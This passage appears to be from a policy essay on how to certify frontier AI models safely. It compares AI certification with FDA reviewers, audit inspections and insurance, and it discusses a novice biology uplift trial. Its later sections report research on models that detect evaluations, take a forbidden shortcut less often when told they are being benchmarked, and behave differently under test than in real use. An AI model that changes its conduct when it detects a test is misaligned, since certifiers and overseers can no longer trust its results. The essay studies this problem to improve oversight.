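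A company gains less from a lenient reviewer under the FDA's system than from a lenient notified body in Europe, because the FDA can reject the reviewer's recommendation. The FDA can also see which reviewers repeatedly send it weak files. European authorities seldom see a notified body's individual decisions before the products go on sale.

The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* shows how often the agency disagrees with private reviewers. In the year to September 2023, 59 applications from these reviewers reached an outcome. The reviewers had recommended clearing all 59. The FDA cleared 53 and refused two, and the companies withdrew the other four.

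A reviewer that recommends every application could be careful or lenient. Reviewers let companies fix problems before the file goes to the FDA, and one spent 438 days on an application. Companies with hopeless devices may give up during the review. Readers could tell careful reviewers from lenient ones only if the FDA also published how many applications never reached a recommendation.

The numbers are also too small to rank the reviewers. Only two of the nine had at least five completed applications, the minimum for publishing separate results. The FDA refused one of 36 decided applications from one reviewer and one of 19 from the other, so a single different decision could have reversed their order.

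Few companies use the programme. Private reviewers handled about 9% of all 510(k) applications in 2008 but only 2.4% in 2020. One reason is that the FDA often repeated the review, so a company could pay for a private review and still have to wait for the official one. The agency has promised to repeat reviews only when the private reviewer has applied the criteria wrongly or documented its work badly.

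If the FDA never repeats the private reviews, it has no independent way to find out which reviewers deserve its trust, but repeating them all would make them nearly pointless. Repeating a random sample, as the engineers did in Gujarat, would avoid both problems. The FDA can also withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. Its *510(k) Third Party Performance Metrics and Accreditation Status* lists one such withdrawal, that of Accelerated Device Approval Services in August 2021. The firm had misrepresented who carried out its final reviews and misled a client about its dealings with the agency.

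## Checking and penalising the certifier

Accelerated Device Approval Services lost its accreditation because the FDA found out what it had done. A certifier that thinks only about money will weigh that kind of loss, and the chance of suffering it, against what it can earn by being lenient. It has no reason to give a false pass if

$$G < p \times L$$

Here G is what the certifier gains from leniency, p is the chance that someone discovers the false pass, and L is what the certifier then loses in fines, compensation and future business.

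Suppose Calder hires a certifier called Linden to judge Calder-5. If Linden fails the model, Calder will hire another certifier next time, and Linden will lose $2.5 million in profit. Nobody repeats Linden's tests, so a false pass will be discovered only if there is a disaster and investigators trace it back to the model. If the chance of that is 2%, Linden must stand to lose more than $125 million if caught, or the penalty won't deter it from giving a false pass. But if Linden is worth $20 million, no regulator or court can take that much from it.

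Now suppose a regulator back-checks 20% of Linden's judgements, the rate used in Gujarat, and a back-check catches 80% of false passes. The chance of discovery rises to 16%, and a loss of about $16 million is enough to deter a false pass. If an outsider also assigns the certifier, Calder can't take its business away, so most of Linden's gain from a false pass disappears. Linden could still gain by skipping the work to save money or by accepting a bribe, and the table uses an assumed value of $500,000 for that gain.

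| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Chance of discovery | Loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calder chooses Linden, no back-checks | $2.5 million | 2% | $125 million |
| Calder chooses Linden, back-checks | $2.5 million | 16% | $16 million |
| Outsider assigns Linden, no back-checks | $0.5 million | 2% | $25 million |
| Outsider assigns Linden, back-checks | $0.5 million | 16% | $3 million |

A penalty deters less the later it arrives. If Linden discounts future money by 10% a year, a $16 million penalty that arrives nine years later is worth $6.8 million today. The first French judgment against TÜV Rheinland took that long.

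Penalties also affect honest certifiers that make mistakes. If one model in five is unsafe and an honest certifier passes 10% of those, then 2% of its judgements are false passes. If each false pass carries a 16% chance of losing $16 million, mistakes cost the certifier about $50,000 per judgement on average, which it will add to its fee. It may also protect itself by failing every borderline model, unless the regulator back-checks fails as well as passes.

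### Bias that a penalty doesn't reach

The condition applies only if Linden knows it is giving a false pass, so it doesn't cover sincere bias. A larger fine might still make a manager ask a colleague to check a reviewer's work, but the colleague also works for Linden and knows who the client is, so may have the same bias.

Assigning the certifier also reduces sincere bias, in principle, because a reviewer who doesn't need to keep a client has less reason to hope for a pass. Another remedy is a blind second review, in which someone else judges the same evidence without knowing the first verdict or who paid for it. The forensic experts who scored offenders differently for the prosecution and the defence needed to know which side had hired them to do so. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist could probably recognise Calder-5 from its test scores, but hiding the first verdict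 is easier. Neither precaution helps if Calder chose the tests and left out those with bad results.

Calder and the certifier would therefore fix the criteria before the trial, writing down how many extra steps count as meaningful help, how many people will take part, and who wins if the result is unclear. Medicine offers some evidence that this matters. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large American heart trials. Of those published before 2000, when researchers rarely had to register their main outcome beforehand, 57% showed a benefit, compared with 8% of those published later. Other things about the trials changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

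### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

Accounting has the longest experience of checking private certifiers. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the biggest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, usually risky ones, and check whether the auditor gathered enough evidence. They don't repeat the audit, so the inspection is a weaker check than a Gujarat back-check.

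The board is supposed to inspect every auditor of a company listed in the United States, but some foreign governments have refused to let it in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it couldn't. The two groups looked alike before inspections began. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often warned that a client might not survive. Their clients also manipulated earnings less.

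The warnings about survival may be a poor measure of quality. Aobdia used the board's own inspection data in *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* and found that audits with such warnings tended to have more deficiencies. An auditor may use the warning as a disclaimer. Lamoreaux's other two measures don't have this problem. The similarity beforehand also makes it harder to attribute the difference to national habits.

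DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied American auditors' opinions on internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of a company's accounts. An auditor that finds a serious weakness must issue an adverse opinion. These opinions had become rare by 2010, when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) told its inspectors to examine this part of the audit more closely. The figures below are for the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC).

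| | 2005 | 2010 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients that received an adverse opinion | 10.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Same, among clients that later had to correct their accounts | 19.9% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Inspected audits with deficiencies in this area | n/a | 3.8% | 32.7% |

DeFond and Lennox reason that a company can't seriously misstate its accounts unless its controls are weak, so every client in the second row deserved an adverse opinion. The Big Four passed 96% of them in 2010 and still passed 91% in 2013. Their 2010 record is worse than that of Gujarat's ordinary auditors, though a pollution reading is easier to get right than a judgement about a company's procedures.

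DeFond and Lennox tested whether the inspections had helped by checking whether a firm issued more adverse opinions after a harsher inspection report. They used 13,933 opinions from 2010 to 2013 and allowed for lasting differences between firms and for the general trend. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% after a very mild report to 5.2% after a very harsh one.

The auditors seem to have done more work, rather than simply failing more clients to protect themselves. They became more likely to fail the clients whose accounts really were wrong, and fees rose at the firms that the board inspects every year. Inspectors had criticised these firms for weak testing and weak evaluation, never for failing to issue an adverse opinion, so a few more adverse opinions wouldn't have satisfied them.

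Earlier research cited by DeFond and Lennox found that American auditors didn't lose much business after a bad inspection report. The reports did damage individual auditors' pay and chances of promotion. The 2017 version adds that most previous studies had found little sign that inspections improved American audits, and that many auditors regard the inspectors' findings as differences of professional judgement.

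Two other studies are consistent with Lamoreaux's findings. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to surprising earnings after inspections began, as would be expected if they trusted the numbers more. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, found that foreign auditors' audits of clients not listed in the United States improved after the auditor's first inspection, beyond any effect of expecting one. The board had no authority to inspect those audits, so fear of getting caught on them is an unlikely explanation. The auditors may have learned something from the inspection, or changed their procedures for all clients.

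Checks do less good when auditors can predict them. Audit firms also inspect their own work, and their teams can often guess which audits will be inspected. According to *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, teams put extra effort into those audits. They kept working harder on that client after a bad rating but relaxed again after a good one.

### When the deficiency rate falls

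The PCAOB's main published measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor signed without enough evidence. Such a deficiency doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Thomson Reuters and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) give these rates for the Big Four.

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
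| Deficient audits | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The drop in deficiencies in 2025 is too large to be chance, but it could be due to either better auditors or more lenient inspectors. The rise after 2010 was also ambiguous, since it came at least partly from inspectors looking harder.

The blog post suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had cut the board's budget and replaced all but one of its members. Audit firms can also challenge draft findings before the public sees them. In 2025 all four firms' reports carried the same date, while in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, which might mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings. The post describes this as speculation, and the law keeps the drafts secret.

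Other figures don't settle whether inspectors became more lenient with the most powerful firms, as the post suspects. Flook (2026) reports that the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in 2025, so inspectors had not become lenient with everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms they examined, down from more than 75% the year before. In October 2026 the board's staff reported improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), but a report from the board's own staff doesn't resolve the doubt about the board.

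Penalties fell more visibly. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, counts 28 disciplinary cases over audits completed in 2025 before the board's chair left in July, and five in the rest of the year. Penalties across the profession totalled $17.6 million that year, roughly what Linden could face for one false pass. The board had also survived an attempt to abolish it, and Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to its budget and about 5% to its staff.

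A regulator of AI certifiers could face the same pressure, so someone needs to check its inspectors too. The EU did this for medical devices by sending experts from other countries when a government examined its own notified bodies. A simpler test would be to give inspectors a few files with known faults and count how many they find.

The PCAOB's new chair wants to use audit firms' own assessments to decide which audits deserve scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This might let the board inspect more audits, but it would give the firms some influence over which audits inspectors choose. Keeping some inspections random would limit that influence.

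### Rotation, consulting and personal liability

American law makes the partner in charge of a listed company's audit hand it over after five years. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, studied a similar rule in China, where records show when auditors made clients correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more common in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner presumably expects the successor to read the file, so rotation acts as a check on the departing partner's work.

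The EU goes further and makes most listed companies change audit firm, normally after ten years. Italy has had such a rule for decades, and *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran et al., 2015) found that the quality of reported earnings there was lower in the first three years after a change than later. New auditors know less about the company, which would be a serious drawback for AI, since few outsiders understand any developer's systems well. It may therefore be better to rotate individual staff than the whole firm.

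The evidence for banning consulting work is weaker than the popularity of such bans suggests. Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients in 2002. *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) compared fees from before the ban with later corrections to the accounts. Companies that had paid their auditor for information systems or internal audit work were not significantly more likely to need corrections, and those that had bought tax advice were less likely to need them. Fees for unspecified services were associated with more corrections. A ban would remove one way for Linden to profit from Calder, but Linden would still depend on Calder's certification fee.

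Making individuals pay for bad certifications may not make them more careful. Partners in British audit firms used to risk their houses and savings if a colleague's audit went wrong, until many firms switched to limited liability. *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability* (Lennox and Li, 2012) found no fall in audit quality after the switch. Partners still had careers and reputations to lose, so this doesn't show that personal consequences are useless.

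### An insurer as certifier

A certifier could instead bear the loss. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to recent American bills and laws under which developers would typically choose and pay the licensed private bodies that certify them. It proposes that governments make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk has its own money at stake.

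Suppose Calder must carry $1 billion of cover, and an insurer estimates a 0.5% chance each year of having to pay the full amount. Its expected loss is $5 million a year. Better filters that cut the chance to 0.1% would reduce that loss by $4 million, so the insurer has a reason to insist on them or offer Calder a discount for using them. Nobody has to catch the insurer being lenient, because it pays when the harm happens. It also pays if it was sincerely wrong, which gives insurance an advantage over fines for deliberate false passes.

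That advantage depends on claims arriving often enough to correct mistakes. A car insurer that underestimates accidents finds out within months. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that ignores it has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its low premiums will attract customers throughout. A developer that takes the cheapest of six quotes will tend to pick the insurer that most underestimates the danger, so insurance can recreate the problem of auditor shopping.

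Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff have argued that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that insurers have priced unfamiliar catastrophes quite well when they knew they were covering them. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 years of running a reactor, while the latest government report put it at one in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, that is the difference between one incident every four years and one every 200. The insurers were much closer. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he did the underlying research before joining it.)

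One good estimate about reactors is encouraging, but a reactor changes much less from year to year than an AI model does. Trout acknowledges this and points out that attacking a live model to see what breaks takes few resources. He also argues that crude premiums, based for instance on company size, would still make developers pay for running more risk. That may be true, but Calder's premium would then be the same whether or not its filters worked, so the insurer would be doing little of a certifier's job.

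A catastrophe could also cost far more than any policy covers. Trout puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. Suppose Calder-5 has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but an insurer with a $1 billion limit expects to pay only $1 million, so it has reason to demand precautions worth only a thousandth of what the risk justifies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in.

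Several proposals try to deal with this gap. An essay in Noema suggests punitive damages, which would let courts make a developer pay extra for an accident that could have been far worse. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory government insurance scheme that charges developers a risk-based fee for each large training run. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) favours an insurance mandate limited to catastrophes, with a specialised insurer and a ban on "pure captives". A pure captive is an insurance company that a firm owns in order to insure itself, so Calder would be certifying itself again if it used one.

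The specialised insurer could be a mutual, which is owned by its customers. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026), who co-founded an AI insurer, proposes that AI developers form a mutual that would enforce standards and review each other's incidents. Each developer would have a reason to care about its rivals' safety, since it would help pay for their accidents. But the members might agree to go easy on one another, and with only a few members, one disaster could bankrupt the mutual. The nuclear industry's institute, by comparison, had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down.

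Whether insurers reduce harm in practice is still disputed. Trout credits them with promoting brick houses, crash ratings for cars and safer factories, and notes that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after American states had made employers clearly liable. Machinery and working conditions also changed a lot in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to insurers. Insurers have also sometimes protected their customers from lawsuits instead of from accidents. After some cyberattacks, they supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, so that no written record would prove negligence.

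Insurance also works only if the law makes the developer pay for harm. In October 2026, the Trump administration embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, according to Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). Some insurers, meanwhile, have started to exclude AI from their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes missing information as the most basic problem, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist.

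One objection, published in Fortune, is that insurers may need trusted outside verifiers before they can judge catastrophic AI risk. If so, insurers would still need certifiers, and the main change would be who pays them. An insurer deciding whether to cover Calder-5 wants to know its weaknesses, so a verifier working for the insurer gains less from leniency than one working for Calder. Once the insurer has sold the policy, however, both it and Calder would rather keep an embarrassing test result out of court.

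## Why an AI safety condition is harder to check than a pollution limit

Even a verifier with every reason to be honest has to find out whether Calder-5 meets its safety condition. This was the easy part in Gujarat, where the engineers who back-checked the pollution auditors measured the same pollutant at the same pipe and compared the two readings. Accuracy bonuses and penalties for false passes depend on a comparison like this, and for some AI safety conditions nobody yet knows how to make one.

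### A trial with 153 novices

The closest real counterpart to Calder's trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave a randomly chosen half of them the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, and Active Site, the non-profit that ran it, gives the success rates in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

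| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The main result, in the fourth row, comes from only four people with AI and five without. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

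Suppose doubling a novice's chance would count as meaningful help. The trial neither showed nor ruled out that the models doubled it. So the verdict again depends on who has the burden of proof, even though this trial had almost four times as many people as Calder's and lasted eight weeks.

The trial was too small because its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from the 6.6% that the internet group actually achieved, each group would need about

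$$(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times \frac{0.066 \times 0.934 + 0.132 \times 0.868}{(0.132 - 0.066)^2} \approx 350 \text{ people}$$

That is 700 people in total. (The first two numbers set the chances of a false alarm and of a miss, at 5% and 10%.)

In other ways the trial is a good model for a certifier. An independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions had ended, which would normally be a warning sign. But they did so before learning who had used AI, so they couldn't have chosen the new mark to favor either group.

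METR (2026) puts the cost at $1.9 million and the time at more than a year for a team of four. Calder's hypothetical sales of $30 million a week would cover that cost in less than eleven hours, so the developer would object far more to the delay than to the bill. METR notes that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

### Results that go out of date

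Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, but participants had spent most of the trial with Opus 4.

Later analysis suggests that this gap matters. Only 12 people with AI managed to assemble the DNA, although Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as ordering the right fragments for it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the participants' notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that many people had ordered several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Their failures were therefore not necessarily due to the obvious cause, a lack of manual skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Only 29 went into their last attempt with fragments and a method that could have worked, so the success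 rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%.

The models in the original trial often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, and think a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect. A certificate based on the original trial would therefore have relied partly on a weakness that later models don't have. A Gujarat auditor's pollution reading also goes out of date, but repeating it takes a day.

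METR suggests running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests for the models released in between. This only works if the developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

### What a failed attempt proves

A pollution reading measures what is in the pipe, whereas an AI test measures what a model did when particular people asked it in a particular way. If the model gives dangerous help even once, the certifier knows it can, but if it never does, the reason may be that the testers asked badly.

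In the novice trial, 40% of participants with AI never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have got them better advice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more effort alone might not have changed much. But METR points out that outsiders can spend months building tools around a model that make it more useful, and a test before release can't include tools that don't exist yet.

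The type of test also affects the verdict. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the laboratory trial with a study of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Both results can be right, because a novice needs both kinds of skill. But a developer that could choose between the tests would have reason to report the one that made its model look safer.

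Most evidence of this kind is weaker than either study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory trials, with eight and ten participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial with no laboratory work, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with an existing one, Kimi K3, and used the result to help judge the risk of release, although the result wasn't statistically significant. The comparison could also make Beam look safe even if it gives dangerous help, because Kimi K3 may give just as much.

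### Tests that the model can recognise

The engineers in Gujarat arrived unannounced, which gave factories no time to prepare. An unannounced test of an AI model may not help, because the model can often detect a test from its questions.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each family of closed models, the newest was the best at telling them apart. The models had to answer a direct question, so this doesn't show how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested.

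Anthropic has inspected the internal activity of its own models to see whether awareness of being tested affects their choices. According to Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company found signs that it had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about how far, or in which direction, the choices changed. Without that information, a certifier has reason to worry about the results but doesn't know how to correct them.

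In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut, and the model took it 34% of the time. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The previous version's rate barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

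*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied at OpenAI did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a false description pushed the results the other way. The error can therefore go in either direction, depending on what the model takes the test to be about, so a certifier can't reliably compensate by setting a stricter limit.

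*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results weren't reliable. An honest certifier should decline in that situation, and a certification law needs to specify what happens next. If the developer may release the model anyway, declining has the same effect as passing it.

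Testing with real conversations avoids some of this. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes identifying details and has the new model continue them. An outsider can't do this without the company's logs. OpenAI has also tried the method with about 100,000 public conversations, but warns that older ones may miss failures that now occur in private use.

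Even a perfect sample of real use gives little information about rare events. If 100,000 conversations contain no example of some dangerous behaviour, the certifier can only be 95% sure that it happens in fewer than about one in 33,000 conversations. A model that has a hundred million conversations a day could still do it about 3,000 times a day.

### No outcome to score the verdict against

Researchers could judge Gujarat's auditors by the back-checks, and accounting firms by clients that later had to correct their accounts. Medical device regulators have recalls as evidence. Calder's condition has no such record, and building one would require outbreaks that everyone hopes to avoid. If Linden passes Calder-5 and no outbreak follows, that may be because Linden was right or because nobody tried to use the model to cause one.

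Certifiers have to rely on experts to translate a test result into a risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They thought a human-caused outbreak would then be twice as likely. Their estimates moved closer together after they saw the mid-2025 results and each other's forecasts, but that doesn't show the estimates were accurate.

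These forecasters made one prediction that could be checked. Before seeing the novice trial's results, they expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecasters erred in the cautious direction by overestimating how much AI would help, but they could underestimate it next time.

A partial substitute is to test the certifier on a model whose faults are already known, as journalists tested European notified bodies with a fake hip. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. A regulator could slip such models in among the real ones and count how many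 each certifier passes. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the results would probably overstate the certifier's ability.

### What the certifier needs to see

To repeat one of Calder's tests, a certifier needs the prompts, the scoring rules and almost exactly the version of the model that Calder tested. It needs that model both with the safeguards on, to find out whether attackers can get past them, and with them off, to find out what the attackers would gain. Internal logs let the certifier see tests that Calder ran but didn't report, and staff can explain the logs.

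Developers usually grant less access. In a report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, concedes that a near-identical model and full documentation are often difficult to get. It says a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful", and it recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". There are good security reasons for this, since a thief could steal a model without safeguards from the certifier as well as from the developer. But this approach lets the developer, which has an interest in the outcome, decide what is necessary.

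In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He said that at Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove confidential material but couldn't remove a finding because it was unfavourable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko collects objections from people who know the work. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, because a million files are as useless as none. He also expects auditors who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks to become reluctant to criticise staff they have befriended.

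Chiodo's two points conflict. Talking to staff every day is the best way for auditors to understand a model, but it is also the most likely way for them to lose their objectivity, as TÜV Rheinland's French auditors seem to have done at PIP. Rotating the embedded auditors and having someone who works off site write the verdict might preserve most of the benefit.

Qualified assessors are also harder to find. In Gujarat, any engineering college could supply someone able to measure oxygen demand. The Frontier Model Forum says that few experts know both how to draw out a model's abilities and a field such as biology. Many of them work for developers, and those who have left may still own shares. Even the novice trial depended on the industry. The Forum helped pay for it and had a seat on its advisory board, and staff from six developers helped design it. The funders had no authority over the design,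 and because the assessment was blind, it is hard to see how anyone could have biased the results. But a strict ban on ties to developers would have removed much of the available expertise.

### Which conditions suit which certifier

These difficulties don't affect every safety condition equally.

| Kind of condition | Example | How a second team can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Can be counted | A named filter covers every route by which customers reach the model | Send harmless trigger requests by each route and inspect the records |
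| Can be repeated with effort | Specialists can't get past the filters in 200 hours | Give other specialists the same model and the same hours |
| Rests on expert judgement | The help that the model gives novices isn't "meaningful" | Ask other experts, who may disagree |

For conditions that anyone can verify by counting, a developer's own declaration may be enough, provided that inspectors arrive at random and a false declaration carries a heavy penalty. Gujarat is a good guide because a company that falsely reports running a filter is lying, much like an auditor who invents a reading. But checking only these conditions is dangerous. Responsible Care's auditors confirmed that companies had systems for managing pollution, yet emissions didn't change.

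A private certifier can test the filters by attacking them, provided that an outsider assigns the certifier, the fee is fixed and a second team repeats some of the work. Repeating the work is easier for AI than for pollution, because a factory's waste changes between visits, while Calder can store an exact copy of Calder-5 and give it to both teams. The teams may still get different results because one is more skilful or luckier, so a regulator should look at a certifier's record over many attempts. Large novice trials are too slow to be part of any single release, so a public body or a shared fund could run them on a regular schedule and publish the results for all certifiers to use.

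Private certification is least suitable for conditions that rest on expert judgement. A lenient certifier could defend almost any verdict as a difference of opinion, so it would almost never be caught, and no realistic penalty would deter it. A public agency is better placed to decide because it doesn't lose a client by refusing, and it can publish its reasons and get a second opinion from experts who haven't seen the first. Its officials would also be guessing, and they would still need the skill to do it well. Their only advantage is that they gain less from guessing in the developer's favour.

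Lawmakers can also make the hardest judgement matter less by requiring every developer to apply stronger protections whenever it can't rule out that its model gives dangerous help, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The certifier would then spend less time judging whether two extra steps in a trial are meaningful and more time checking whether the filters work, which a second team can test. The rule would lead to some unnecessary safeguards, and it wouldn't help with dangers that nobody can reliably guard against, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested.

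## Private auditors under the new AI laws

Outside assessors already examine frontier models, but mostly on terms the developer sets. According to Brundage and colleagues, most assessments use only public information and products anyone can buy. An assessor who wants to see more has to negotiate a private contract, and outsiders rarely learn its terms. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results.

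METR's work for Anthropic in 2025 is a fairly good example of such a review. Anthropic asked METR to review its report on the risk that its models might deliberately sabotage people's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and both documents were public. METR doesn't charge AI companies for this kind of work, which removes most of the financial conflict of interest, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But Anthropic still chose the reviewer, and METR can only do such reviews if developers keep inviting it.

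In 2026 Illinois, California and Connecticut passed laws that give private assessors a formal role, and members of Congress proposed a national system. How much these assessors can tell the public depends partly on how far they look beyond what the developer tells them.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an auditor checks for itself. Applied to Calder-5, they might work like this:

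- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly reaches conclusions about one system. It might run its own tests on Calder-5 but accept Calder's statement that the trial of forty graduates was the only one.
- **Level 2** requires more confidential material, less trust in the company's statements and a look at the company as a whole. The auditor might search Calder's records for unreported trials and interview the people who ran them.
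- **Level 3** takes still fewer assumptions for granted. The auditor might check whether those records are themselves complete.
- **Level 4** is enough to rule out any significant deception by the company, such as PIP's hidden gel.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Unless that changes soon, an auditor that follows the law perfectly in 2028 still won't be able to rule out deception by the developer.

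The levels measure evidence, so they don't settle who should choose or pay the auditor. If Calder hires a level 2 auditor and can replace it next year, the auditor has enough access to discover an unreported trial but also has a reason to call it unimportant. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms that make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and a body modelled on the accounting board, the PCAOB, to check the auditors.

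They also propose a way to deal with results that go out of date. An auditor would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stopped being true. For example, a finding that Calder-5's filters work would lapse if Calder changed the filters.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test AI models, certify products or insure AI, and those organisations would gain from more auditing. But the proposal would also restrict how such organisations work, which is some evidence that self-interest didn't motivate it.

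### What Illinois requires

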